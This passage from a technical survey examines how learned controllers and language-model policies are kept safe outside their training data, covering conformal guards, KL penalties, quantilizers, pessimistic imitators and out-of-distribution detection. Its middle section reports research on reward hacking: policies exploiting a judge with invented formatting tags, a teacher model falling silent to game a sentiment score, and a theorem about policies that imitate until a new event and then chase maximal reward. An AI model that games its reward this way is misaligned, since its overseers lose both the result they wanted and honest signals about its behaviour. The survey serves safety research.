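Adaptive conformal inference, which both ACoFi and Cao and Bansal's filter use, doesn't need exchangeability. It starts with a target error rate α and keeps a running level α_t. After each step it adds λα to this level if the score was within its limit and subtracts λ(1−α) if it wasn't. A lower level means a larger margin. If α_t starts at α, the average error rate over T steps differs from α by at most

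(max{α, 1−α} + λ)/(Tλ).

Both groups used α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05. Over 100 steps the bound is then 0.2 ± 0.17, which allows up to 37 errors. Over 1,000 steps it allows up to 217.

The bound doesn't limit when these errors occur. Suppose ACoFi's score is zero for the first 80 steps, so that α_t rises from 0.2 to 1, and the dynamics then change so that every score is positive. Each error lowers α_t by only 0.04, and ACoFi takes its margin from the ranking of past scores, in which the 80 zeros come first, so the margin stays at zero for the next 20 steps. At 15 steps per second, the robot would operate for more than a second without added caution. The error rate over the 100 steps would be exactly 20%, as intended. A larger λ wouldn't shorten this delay, because α_t would also have risen further during the first 80 steps.

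For ACoFi, an error means that the learned safety estimate fell by more than the margin. For Cao and Bansal's filter, it means that the latent prediction missed by more than the radius. Neither is the same as an accident, so Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft.

Cao and Bansal also cap the radius, because a very large one would include latent states that make no physical sense. They set the cap by ordinary conformal prediction on held-out trajectories, so their full guarantee does require exchangeability. They acknowledge that filtering can violate this assumption if the calibration data contain no recovery actions. With the settings of the tomato experiment and 100 steps, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 75% that the radius is too small in at most 62% of the steps. This guarantee would no longer apply on a slippery floor, because the new trajectories would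 not resemble the calibration ones.

An engineer can at least monitor whether exchangeability still holds. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests ranking each new case against the earlier ones and accumulating the evidence in a statistic that tends to grow only if the distribution has shifted. Like the gap between predicted and observed states, this statistic can reveal a shift only after the shift has begun to affect the robot.

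## What happens when a policy is held close to a learned reference policy?

Filters and density guards check what a system does while it runs. Another protection, widely used by developers of language models, penalises a policy during training for behaving differently from a reference policy, which is usually a learned imitation of people. The penalty needs no separate density model, because the reference policy gives an exact probability for every action. But where data are scarce, those probabilities may not match how the people it imitates would behave.

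### The penalty and its optimum

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Developers first train it to predict human text. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the reward of its answers. The reward often comes from a reward model, a second network that has learned to predict which answers people prefer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a policy trained on this reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors, much as a planner exploits those of a dynamics model. The usual remedy is to maximise

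E[r(x,y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

Here r(x,y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) over answers sampled from π. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training can apply the penalty token by token.

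The policy that maximises this objective gives each output a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x,y)/β). *GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the reference gives two outputs the same probability, only their rewards determine which is more probable under this policy.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) describes how a reward model can be right about typical answers and still mislead training. Suppose all answers deserve the same reward, but the reward model overrates 0.1% of the reference's answers by 1. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of those answers by e^10, about 22,000, so it produces them 96% of the time. An expert who checked 300 of the reference's answers beforehand would have a 74% chance of seeing none of the overrated ones.

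The example also shows that if the reference produces a behaviour with probability p, the penalty for making that behaviour certain is ln(1/p) nats. This is 6.9 nats when p is 0.001 and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million.

### Imitation controls the wrong divergence

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three policies: the trusted policy, such as that of the people who produced the data; the learned policy, which imitates it; and the new policy, which reinforcement learning produces. Imitation makes KL(trusted‖learned) small, and the penalty keeps KL(new‖learned) small. Safety requires KL(new‖trusted) to be small, but this doesn't follow from the other two being small.

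Their counterexample has two outcomes, one good and one bad. Suppose the trusted policy never produces the bad one, the learned policy produces it with probability 0.5%, and the new policy copies the learned one exactly. Then KL(trusted‖learned) is about 0.005 and KL(new‖learned) is zero, but KL(new‖trusted) is infinite. Putting a small probability on outcomes that the trusted policy never produces barely increases the first divergence or the maximum-likelihood loss.

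An infinite divergence may be less serious than it sounds, since the bad outcome still happens only once in 200 cases. An optimizer rewarded for that outcome is a greater danger, because it can make the outcome certain if it is allowed 5.3 nats of divergence from the learned reference policy.

KL divergence still has an advantage over some other measures, such as total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is limited to 0.01, a new policy can devote 1% of its probability to something the reference never does, whereas any finite limit on KL(new‖reference) forbids it. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total-variation limit, only the actions with the highest expected reward gain probability, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself.

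### Why a careful imitator leaves room for simple behaviour

Suppose the delivery firm trains an imitator on its drivers' logs, and then it snows for the first time. The logs are equally consistent with drivers who slow down in snow and drivers who always press the accelerator to the floor in snow. The second hypothesis is absurd to anyone who knows drivers, but it is simple and fits the logs, so an imitator that accounts for its uncertainty must give it some probability.

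The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues makes this precise for an idealised imitator that uses Solomonoff induction. This method assigns an initial weight to every program that could have produced the recorded actions, halving the weight for each additional bit of length. Every such program has a modified version that behaves identically until some new event E and then pursues near-maximal reward. The modification adds Δ bits, which describe E, the reward function, the level of reward to aim for and a search procedure. Both versions make the same predictions until E happens, so no amount of data from before E can change their relative weights.

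The modified programs therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight when E happens. A new policy can copy the reference until then without diverging from it, then switch to behavior that earns near-maximal reward and diverge by at most Δ·ln 2 nats in total from then on. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying, which gives a looser but still valid bound.)

If Δ is 1,000 bits, the bound is 693 nats. Over a 1,000-token conversation, that is about 0.7 nats per token, which is too loose to be informative. Over a million tokens, it is 0.0007 nats per token, and a penalty that looks small at each step would allow that much divergence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the average per token.

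More training data helps very little, because it can only make the remaining new events more complex. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, a very short program can describe the billionth step, even though that step is new when it arrives.

The theorem implies danger only if near-maximal reward is harmful, which Cohen and colleagues assume because the reward is imperfect. The danger also depends on an optimizer that can find a policy earning that much reward. No computer can run Solomonoff induction exactly, so it is an empirical question whether trained networks, like Solomonoff induction, avoid giving simple behaviour very low probability.

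### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model then near the state of the art. The trained policy played a teacher, while the unmodified base model played a student and also served as the reference policy. After each student reply, a separate network scored how positive the reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

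They first tried a constant penalty per token but couldn't find a strength that worked. The reward outweighed a weak penalty once the teacher had discovered a high-reward strategy, while a stronger penalty prevented any learning. They then built a network that kept each episode within a total budget of 10 or 20 nats.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned the neutral score of 0.5. The teacher's policy used much of its budget on the first few replies, after which further silence was likely under the base model. It also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards silence with moderate success. When Cohen and colleagues doubled the length of the episodes without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before with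 10 nats and more frequent with 20.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared transcripts and chose the base model's teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7% of comparisons and over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7%.

Under a budget of 10 nats, a policy can be certain to do something only if the reference does it with a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues consider it implausible that even one in 22,000 recorded conversations has a teacher who repeatedly stays silent after remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the new policy is further from people than from their imitation, as the argument predicts. But they didn't measure how often teachers fall silent in the data. A budget of 20 nats would permit behaviour as rare as one in 485 million, so the 20-nat teacher might have fallen silent even if its reference imitated people perfectly.

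Cohen and colleagues did three runs with 20 nats and four with 10, but discarded one of the four because its teacher had earned much less reward. They also acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test the whole theory. In the proof, a policy is simple because it earns the most reward. Silence probably did earn the most reward, but it was simple for a different reason.

### Does the penalty prevent reward hacking?

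Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises the measured reward at the expense of what its designers wanted. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared training with and without a KL penalty for three kinds of reward. Their alternative, gradient regularisation, steers training away from sharp peaks in the reward instead of holding the policy near a reference, on the theory that these peaks are often errors.

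The first two rows of the table give the share of answers that a judge preferred to a reference answer. The other rows give the share of correct answers to school mathematics problems. Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Source of reward (model size) | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model (1.5) | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% | 29.2% |
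| Reward model (3) | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Language-model judge (0.5) | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language-model judge (1.5) | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Fixed rule (0.5) | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Fixed rule (1.5) | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The KL penalty helped whenever a network supplied the reward. It made the most striking difference for the larger model with a language-model judge, where training without the penalty left only 1.9% of answers correct. In such runs, the policy learned to exploit the judge with superfluous brackets and invented formatting tags. When a fixed rule checked the answers, there was less to exploit, and the penalty was useless or harmful. Consistent with this, Ackermann and colleagues report that recent projects have generally dropped the penalty for rule-based rewards.

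*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) supports the same reading. The KL penalty greatly improved the policy when the reward model was an ordinary one, but the policy did better without the penalty when the reward model was trained to give low estimates to unfamiliar answers. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the penalty limits how far a policy can move but does not correct the faulty reward.

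Keeping a policy close to its reference also limits how much it can improve. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained without a penalty exploited its grader at a rate of up to 49.8%. A strong KL penalty reduced this rate to zero, since the reference rarely produces newly discovered exploits, but the model's accuracy also stayed within three percentage points of its level before training. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports that often no penalty strength both stops the hacking and allows the improvement that training on the true reward would bring. The reference in that comparison was a policy already known to be safe, so imitation errors can't explain the result.

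These results show that the penalty is useful against errors in a learned reward. They don't show whether a policy close to an imitation of people is also close to the people themselves, because none of them includes that comparison.

### When the reference is too certain

Many neural networks trained to imitate an expert become more certain of their actions in unfamiliar situations, when they should become less certain. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) studied simulated robots whose reference policy was learned from a small number of expert demonstrations. In each state s, the reference policy gives a Gaussian distribution over actions with mean μ₀(s) and standard deviation σ₀(s). Away from the demonstrations, σ₀ fell towards zero, so the network was most certain about the expert's action in states where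 it had no evidence.

For a new policy with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the penalty for a single action variable is

KL = ln(σ₀/σ) + (σ² + (μ − μ₀)²)/(2σ₀²) − 1/2.

If σ is 0.1 and the two means differ by 0.5, the penalty is 1.6 nats for σ₀ = 0.5, 12.5 for σ₀ = 0.1 and about 1,300 for σ₀ = 0.01. Its gradient grows as 1/σ₀², so training pulls the new policy strongly towards an action that is little more than a guess.

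To test this, Rudner and colleagues kept the reference's mean actions fixed and varied only its variance. With smaller variances, the penalty and the gradients exploded, and the robots learned slowly or not at all. Using ensembles of networks didn't fully prevent the variance from collapsing. Setting a minimum variance didn't solve the problem either, because a constant variance still pulls the policy towards the reference's bad guesses far from the data.

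Using a Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations, as the reference policy solved the problem. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, every reference policy used the same mean actions, which alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Policies trained with variances from neural networks reached at most 20% success and later got worse, while those trained with the Gaussian process's variance reached nearly 100%.

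A wide reference distribution weakens the penalty in unfamiliar states, so the policy is freer to explore. That helped here because the reward correctly recorded whether the door was open and the simulated hand could fail without harm. If the reward is faulty, the policy can exploit the same freedom, which is the loophole Cohen and colleagues describe. The KL penalty can't resolve this conflict, because a wide distribution may mean either that people do many different things in a state or that nobody knows what they do there.

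### Quantilizers

A policy can also limit how much more likely each action becomes than under a base distribution, such as the actions people would take. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, summarises one such proposal, the quantilizer, by the institute's Jessica Taylor. A 0.01-quantilizer ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top 1% of the base distribution. No action becomes more than 100 times as likely as under that distribution, so the expected cost is at most 100 times as high, for any cost function. Among all strategies with this limit, the quantilizer has the highest expected utility.

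A quantilizer caps how much each answer's probability can rise above its probability under the reference policy. This is stricter than a limit on KL divergence, which constrains only the average log ratio between the two policies' probabilities. With a KL limit of 10 nats, a policy can put 10% of its probability on an answer that has probability 10^(−43) under the reference. A quantilizer that multiplies probabilities by at most e^10 could raise that answer's probability only to about 2×10^(−39).

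The bound depends on the expected cost under the distribution the quantilizer actually draws from. Suppose the firm's drivers take a dangerous shortcut on one trip in 100,000. A 0.01-quantilizer based on their true behaviour takes it on at most one trip in 1,000. If a learned imitation of the drivers overestimates their rate as one in 1,000, the quantilizer may take the shortcut on as many as one trip in 10. MIRI notes that the method depends strongly on how one specifies the base distribution, and that it behaves poorly in repeated games, where the factors from successive steps multiply.

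Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that quantilizers in practice have only samples from the base distribution. The guarantee also requires a limit on how much better the true result can be than the score indicates. Carey trained quantilizers on human recordings of three games with a misleading score. They did better than policies that maximised the score in all three games. They did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, including the only one where the theory offered a guarantee. In the third, a hopping robot, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, although the top 1% of its 3,835 recordings is only about 38.

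### Using the lowest plausible probability

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose an imitator that distinguishes its own uncertainty about the demonstrator from variation in the demonstrator's behavior. It keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. These minimums add up to less than 1 whenever the models' predictions differ. With the remaining probability, the imitator lets the demonstrator choose the action and learns from that choice.

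Suppose that on the first snowy morning, three models of the firm's drivers remain plausible.

| Model | Weight | Slow down | Keep speed | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| C | 1% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Minimum | | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator uses the weighted average, so an optimizer can make acceleration certain with a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the imitator. The pessimistic imitator gives all three actions a probability of zero and leaves the decision to a driver. If the driver slows down, that one observation eliminates model C. The minimum probabilities in the same situation would then be 0.6, 0.3 and 0, and the imitator would consult the driver only 10% of the time.

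If the set includes the true demonstrator, the minimum cannot exceed the demonstrator's probability for any action. Cohen and colleagues show that KL(new‖pessimistic) is therefore at least as large as KL(new‖trusted), so a limit on the first also limits the second. Ordinary imitation doesn't guarantee this. The set consists of every model whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked at least as high, including itself. If α is below δ times the prior weight of the demonstrator's model, then with probability at least 1 − δ the set contains the true demonstrator at every step. Nobody knows that prior weight in practice, and choosing a small α to be safe admits more models and causes more requests for help.

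The imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, since the sum of the cubes of their probabilities over all steps is finite. In a simulated travel agency with about half a million possible demonstrators, clients wanted a recommendation at roughly three eighths of the 32,768 steps. The imitator needed help an average of 487 times, so it handled about 96% of the recommendations by itself. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

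Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently for a large language model. An ensemble of networks could stand in for the set of plausible models, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. If all its members overestimate the probability of the same harmful action, the minimum of their estimates will also be too high.

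## Can the circularity be broken, and at what price?

Recorded data alone can't show how the system behaves where nothing was recorded. A guard that works there must rely on an assumption about the system, new data, feedback while the system runs, or a controller that doesn't use the learned model.

### When can a learner recognise unfamiliar inputs?

In learning theory's version of the detection problem, the learner receives samples only from the familiar distribution and must later tell familiar inputs from those of a second distribution it has never seen. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when an algorithm can, for every pair of distributions in a given collection, approach the lowest possible error as it receives more samples.

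No algorithm can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs for every possible pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, because the two may overlap. Even without overlap, detection can remain impossible when the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension, a condition that normally suffices for ordinary learning. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs to which the class can give every combination of yes and no answers.

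Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, allowed any detector and let the required number of samples depend on the unknown distributions. OOD detection was still unsolvable in general, even when the familiar and unfamiliar distributions didn't overlap, because any finite dataset is consistent with infinitely many familiar distributions. Suppose a van's logs contain speeds of 10 and 11 m/s but not 10.5. It could be that 10.5 is an ordinary speed, or that only a faulty sensor would report it, and the logs are consistent with both.

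The problem becomes solvable if every unfamiliar input lies more than τ from every possible familiar one. A detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a recorded one then never accepts an unfamiliar input. It may still reject familiar inputs, and more data reduce these false alarms, but the amount needed depends heavily on the dimension. Suppose familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of 1, and τ is 0.5. If the cube is divided into cells small enough that any two points in a cell are within τ of each other, about 37 samples per cell keep the average false-alarm rate below 1%. That takes about 330 samples in two dimensions, where 9 cells suffice, and about 10^15 in the hopping robot's 15 dimensions.

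Garov and Chaudhuri also prove that detection is possible if the familiar inputs have a density and fill a convex region. A detector can then accept everything between recorded points. If the recorded vans pass a traffic island on the left or the right, this detector would also accept positions on the island. The distance assumption fails on the mountain road, where the first metre of ice lies right beside dry tarmac. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

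### Abstaining without estimating a density

A learner can also check whether the data determine the outcome at an input, instead of how common the input is. Suppose the firm assumes that each bend has one critical speed, below which vans hold the road and above which they skid. On one bend, vans held the road at every recorded speed up to 40 km/h and skidded at every recorded speed of 60 km/h or more. Any critical speed between 40 and 60 fits these logs, so the learner abstains in that range and predicts elsewhere. It can safely predict that a van will hold the road at 15 km/h even if nobody has taken the bend that slowly, whereas a density guard would reject that speed.

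*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into an algorithm called Rejectron. It first fits a classifier h to labelled training data. Given a batch of unlabelled test inputs, it then searches the same class of models for a second classifier that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees on as many test inputs as possible. Rejectron abstains wherever the two disagree, and repeats the search until no such classifier disagrees with h on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs.

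Rejectron is accurate because the true rule belongs to the class and fits the training data, which makes it a possible rival to h. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the true rule would disagree with it wherever h was wrong, and the search would not have stopped. Rejectron never abstains on a training input, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same source. With n training inputs, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, the error and abstention rates are both of order √(d/n), ignoring logarithms. Without distribution shift, the error would be of order d/n. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no learner can improve on the √(d/n) rate for every class.

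Rejectron may abstain on every input from a different source, which could leave a planner with no permitted action.

A planner can at least supply unlabelled inputs without extra work, since it generates thousands of candidates before acting. The guarantee holds even if an adversary who knows h chooses the batch. However, it limits the share of errors in the batch, not the error at the candidate the planner picks. With d = 10, 9,000 training inputs and 9,000 candidates, the bound is about 18%. Predictions could therefore be wrong for as many as 1,600 candidates, and the planner can fail by picking any one of them.

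The class of rules must also include the true rule. If every rule in the class describes dry roads, all the rules that fit the logs may make the same prediction for the icy pass, and Rejectron will not abstain there. A neural network can represent far more rules, including one that matches the logs and predicts ice elsewhere. But a network with a million weights typically has a VC dimension of at least about a million, and the bound then stays above 100% without about 53 million training inputs and as many test inputs. Rejectron still has an advantage over an ordinary ensemble because it searches for disagreement instead of relying on random starting weights to produce it.

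### Certifying a whole batch, or one input at a time

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the test sample as a whole. If it accepts, its classifier must, with high probability, have low error on the test distribution. If the test inputs follow the training distribution, the learner must usually accept.

One method computes the moments of the test sample up to degree k (the means of the variables, their squares, their products and so on) and rejects the sample if any of them differ too much from the training values. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. If enough moments match, polynomials that are close on the training data are also close on the test data. The method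 works for rules that lie between two polynomials that are close to each other on average.

In 15 dimensions there are 3,875 moments up to degree 4, far fewer than the number of cells needed to describe a density. But the published guarantees assume that the training inputs follow a known, convenient distribution, such as a Gaussian, and that the rule is simple, such as a flat boundary or a small decision tree. For convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that any such learner needs time exponential in the dimension. A planner that deliberately departs from recorded behaviour may also fail the test every time, and a certificate that holds on average gives little information about one selected plan.

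A deployed system receives inputs one at a time. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) models this as a stream of ordinary inputs into which an adversary inserts others. The learner is penalized for abstaining on ordinary inputs but not on inserted ones, and it isn't told which are which. Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, found nearly the best possible trade-offs. If the learner knows the ordinary distribution, over 10,000 steps with d = 10 it makes at most 320 mistakes and abstains on an average of at most two ordinary inputs.

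A planner doesn't know that distribution. If the learner doesn't know it and the adversary fixes the inserted inputs in advance, the best balance is on the order of √(dT) mistakes and as many needless abstentions over T steps, again about 320 here. But a planner's inputs depend on what has already happened, and for that case Blanchard and colleagues need further assumptions about the class. With the constants set to 1, their bound for linear rules in 15 dimensions exceeds a million mistakes in a million steps. The learner also has to make real mistakes to learn, and 320 skids would be too many for a delivery firm.

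### Collecting data where the planner goes

Engineers often fit a model, try the resulting controller, record what happens and fit the model again. In *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2012) worked out when this practice has a guarantee.

They first analysed a planner that learns from one fixed batch. Let ε be the model's average error on the batch, and C^π the concentrability coefficient of a policy π, its largest density ratio q/P. If π̂ is the best policy according to the model, its cost exceeds that of any other policy π by at most

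½(C^π̂ + C^π)·S·ε,

where S depends on the range of costs and the horizon. A large C^π means only that the data don't cover the alternative policy. The harmful term is C^π̂, because nobody knows in advance where the learned policy will go. In the gravel shortcut example it was about 5,000.

Their iterative method removes this term. In each round, half of the new data come from a fixed exploration distribution, such as an expert's driving, and half from running the current policy, so every policy contributes data from the states it visits. The model learns from all the data so far, and the planner uses it to compute the next policy. If e_own is the model's average error on the current policy's pairs and e_exp is its average error on the exploration data, the bound contains ½(e_own + C^π·e_exp). Since C^π is at least 1, this is at most C^π times the average error on the half-and-half mixture.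 With C^π = 2, the factor in front of the error falls from about 2,500 to 2.

The model in each round is trained before any data is collected from the policy it produces, so it can still be badly wrong about the states that policy reaches. Ross and Bagnell therefore require a no-regret learner, whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A planner may exploit an error once, but the next model is trained on the result. The guarantee applies to the best policy found, or to one picked at random from all the rounds. It also requires that some model in the class can fit all the data, including the data from the ice. If none can, the method may fail, but the high training error will reveal it.

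Ross and Bagnell compared the two approaches on a simulated helicopter with 21 state and 4 control dimensions, using three exploration distributions. The iterative method eventually hovered well with all three, while the batch method did so with only one. Ross and Bagnell ended any training flight that strayed too far from hovering, since a real helicopter would then need rescuing. The theory doesn't cover how much damage the early policies do. Refitting also isn't always enough in practice, as it raised success on only one of Agrawal and colleagues' three tasks.

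### Using warning signals to choose new data

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, reverse the use of an unfamiliarity signal. Instead of keeping the planner away from uncertain regions, they send it there to collect data. They trained a world model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks and computed three signals from its predictions:

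- how much a predicted latent state changes when the model turns it into an image and encodes it again;
- how much the prediction still moves in the later steps of generating it;
- how much predictions differ when generation starts from different random noise.

They divided each signal by the usual amount of motion in the task, because fast scenes raise all three. On about 9,000 held-out sequences from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about −0.80 with the quality of the model's predictions.

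For ten new tasks, they collected 50 trajectories per task in several ways, retrained the model and planned with it. Scores in the table range from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Source of new data | Planning score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.276 |
| Random actions | 0.228 |
| Seeking high values of the first signal | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 0.362 |
| Human play | 0.362 |
| All sources combined | 0.390 |

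The signal-seeking data gave 57% of the improvement that expert data gave, without requiring an expert. Retraining on random actions made planning worse, so more data doesn't always help. These scores average only three episodes per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

The signals come from the same learned model whose errors they are meant to find, but mistakes in the signals matter less here than in a guard. A false alarm wastes one trajectory. A missed region stays unexplored, though the planner may still find it later and record the result, as in Ross and Bagnell's method. On the new tasks, the first signal averaged 3.8 before retraining and 1.1 after retraining on the data it was used to select, so it did respond to unfamiliar scenes. But the method deliberately steers towards situations the model can't predict, which is dangerous on a mountain road, though harmless in a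 simulator.

### Learning from other drivers' failures

Some policy has to visit the unfamiliar states, but it doesn't have to be the planner. In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) staged failures in the driving simulator CARLA. They recorded 22 million steps from an expert driving policy, 13 partly trained drivers, and an expert disturbed by noise and scripted mistakes. The recordings contain 30,566 collisions. The expert policy labelled every state with the action it would have taken there. Scripted mistakes that withheld braking began only if the expert could still stop in time afterwards.

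A world model trained on these data then drove for a million more steps (about 28 hours) and kept learning from its own driving. Qu and colleagues tested each version on 76 routes with three random seeds. The driving score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other infractions.

| Controller | Driving score | Vehicle collisions per 100 km | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km |
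|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation of the expert | 0.647 | 27.9 | 19.5 |
| Planner | 0.620 | 31.7 | 20.6 |
| Planner with a penalty for predicted collisions | 0.702 | 28.3 | 12.7 |
| The same, refitted on its own driving | 0.768 | 20.6 | 8.8 |

Refitting raised the score by 0.07 on routes in the four towns used for refitting, but didn't change it in the two towns where the planner had never driven. Refitting only the dynamics model to the new driving, while keeping the predictors of reward and collision risk fixed, raised the score by only 0.02, which was not statistically significant.

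Qu and colleagues then added 6.5 million steps aimed at encounters with pedestrians, which were rare in the original data. After retraining and another million steps of refitting, pedestrian collisions fell to 5.5 per 100 km. That rate would still be far too high on a real road, although these results came from dense simulated traffic.

This approach requires tens of thousands of crashes, which is practical only in a simulator. Qu and colleagues suggest a proving ground with a safety driver as an alternative, provided that every staged mistake is recoverable. Data on unrecoverable mistakes must usually come from a simulator, whose model of ice could also be wrong.

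### Expanding outward from a known safe region

Real systems can sometimes explore in small steps, using earlier measurements to check that each step is safe. Suppose the firm measures a van's grip margin on the icy pass, where zero means the van starts to slide. At 10 km/h the margin is 0.6. If the engineer knows that the margin falls by at most 0.04 for each additional km/h, every speed up to 25 km/h is safe. A test at 25 km/h gives a margin of 0.3, which extends the safe range to 32.5 km/h. If the margin actually falls by 0.02 per km/h, the van slides at 40 km/h, and each test halves the remaining distance to that limit without crossing it.

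Everything depends on the smoothness assumption. With an assumed limit of 0.01 instead of 0.04, the first calculation would approve 70 km/h.

Each small step must also leave a safe route back to the known region, because a van that can creep safely down a slope may be unable to climb back up. This kind of exploration can't cross a dangerous stretch to reach a safe area beyond it. In many dimensions, it needs a large number of tests to expand the known region in every direction.

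### Fallbacks that don't use the learned model

A fallback such as stopping can protect the system even if no one knows what lies outside the data. But it needs a rule for when to take over, and that rule must not depend on the learned model either. If the rule relied on a density model that rated an icy pass as familiar, for example, it would never trigger the brakes there.

A simple physical rule can do this job. An independent distance sensor can trigger the brakes whenever the clear road ahead is barely longer than the braking distance, v²/(2a). On a dry road, with a deceleration a of 5 m/s², a van that can see 50 metres ahead can drive at up to 22 m/s. On ice, where a might be 1 m/s², the limit is 10 m/s. A rule that cannot recognise ice must assume the lower deceleration everywhere, which makes the firm's deliveries slower on dry roads.

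Handing over to a person also takes time. If a driver needs five seconds to take control of a van moving at 15 m/s, the van travels 75 metres in the meantime. The pessimistic imitator from the previous section avoids this problem by requesting help before it acts, which works only if the decision can wait.

Some systems, such as a drone in flight or a van that is already sliding, have no independent fallback. Switching off a patient's heart pump may be more dangerous than any setting a learned policy would choose. Even a stationary car can be a hazard to others. In a second simulator, where recorded traffic didn't react to the car, Qu and colleagues found that slowing down could cause a rear-end collision. In such cases the controller has to keep the system away from states without an escape. Identifying those states requires a model, though a cautious one written by hand may be enough.

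### What each route takes from outside the dataset

| Route | What it adds to the dataset | What happens on the icy pass |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | A gap, a limit on slopes or a class of possible rules | The guard works if the assumption allows for ice |
| New data | Visits to unfamiliar states | The model improves after somebody has driven there |
| Feedback during operation | Measurements or corrections after each action | The controller reacts once the van behaves unexpectedly |
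| Independent controller | Physical limits and separate sensors | The van can stop if it was already driving slowly enough |

Combining approaches can reduce their drawbacks. A safety driver makes it less dangerous to collect new data, and can use a smoothness assumption to decide how far to go in one step. Comparing predictions with observations requires no labels or extra trips, but this feedback can't prevent the first surprise. It is most useful when the system can survive that surprise and then stop.

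The hardest case is a system that can't stop and can't survive its first serious mistake. Feedback comes too late to correct it, so most new data must come from a simulator. Its safety then depends on whether the people who built the simulator knew about the hazards it will meet, such as ice.
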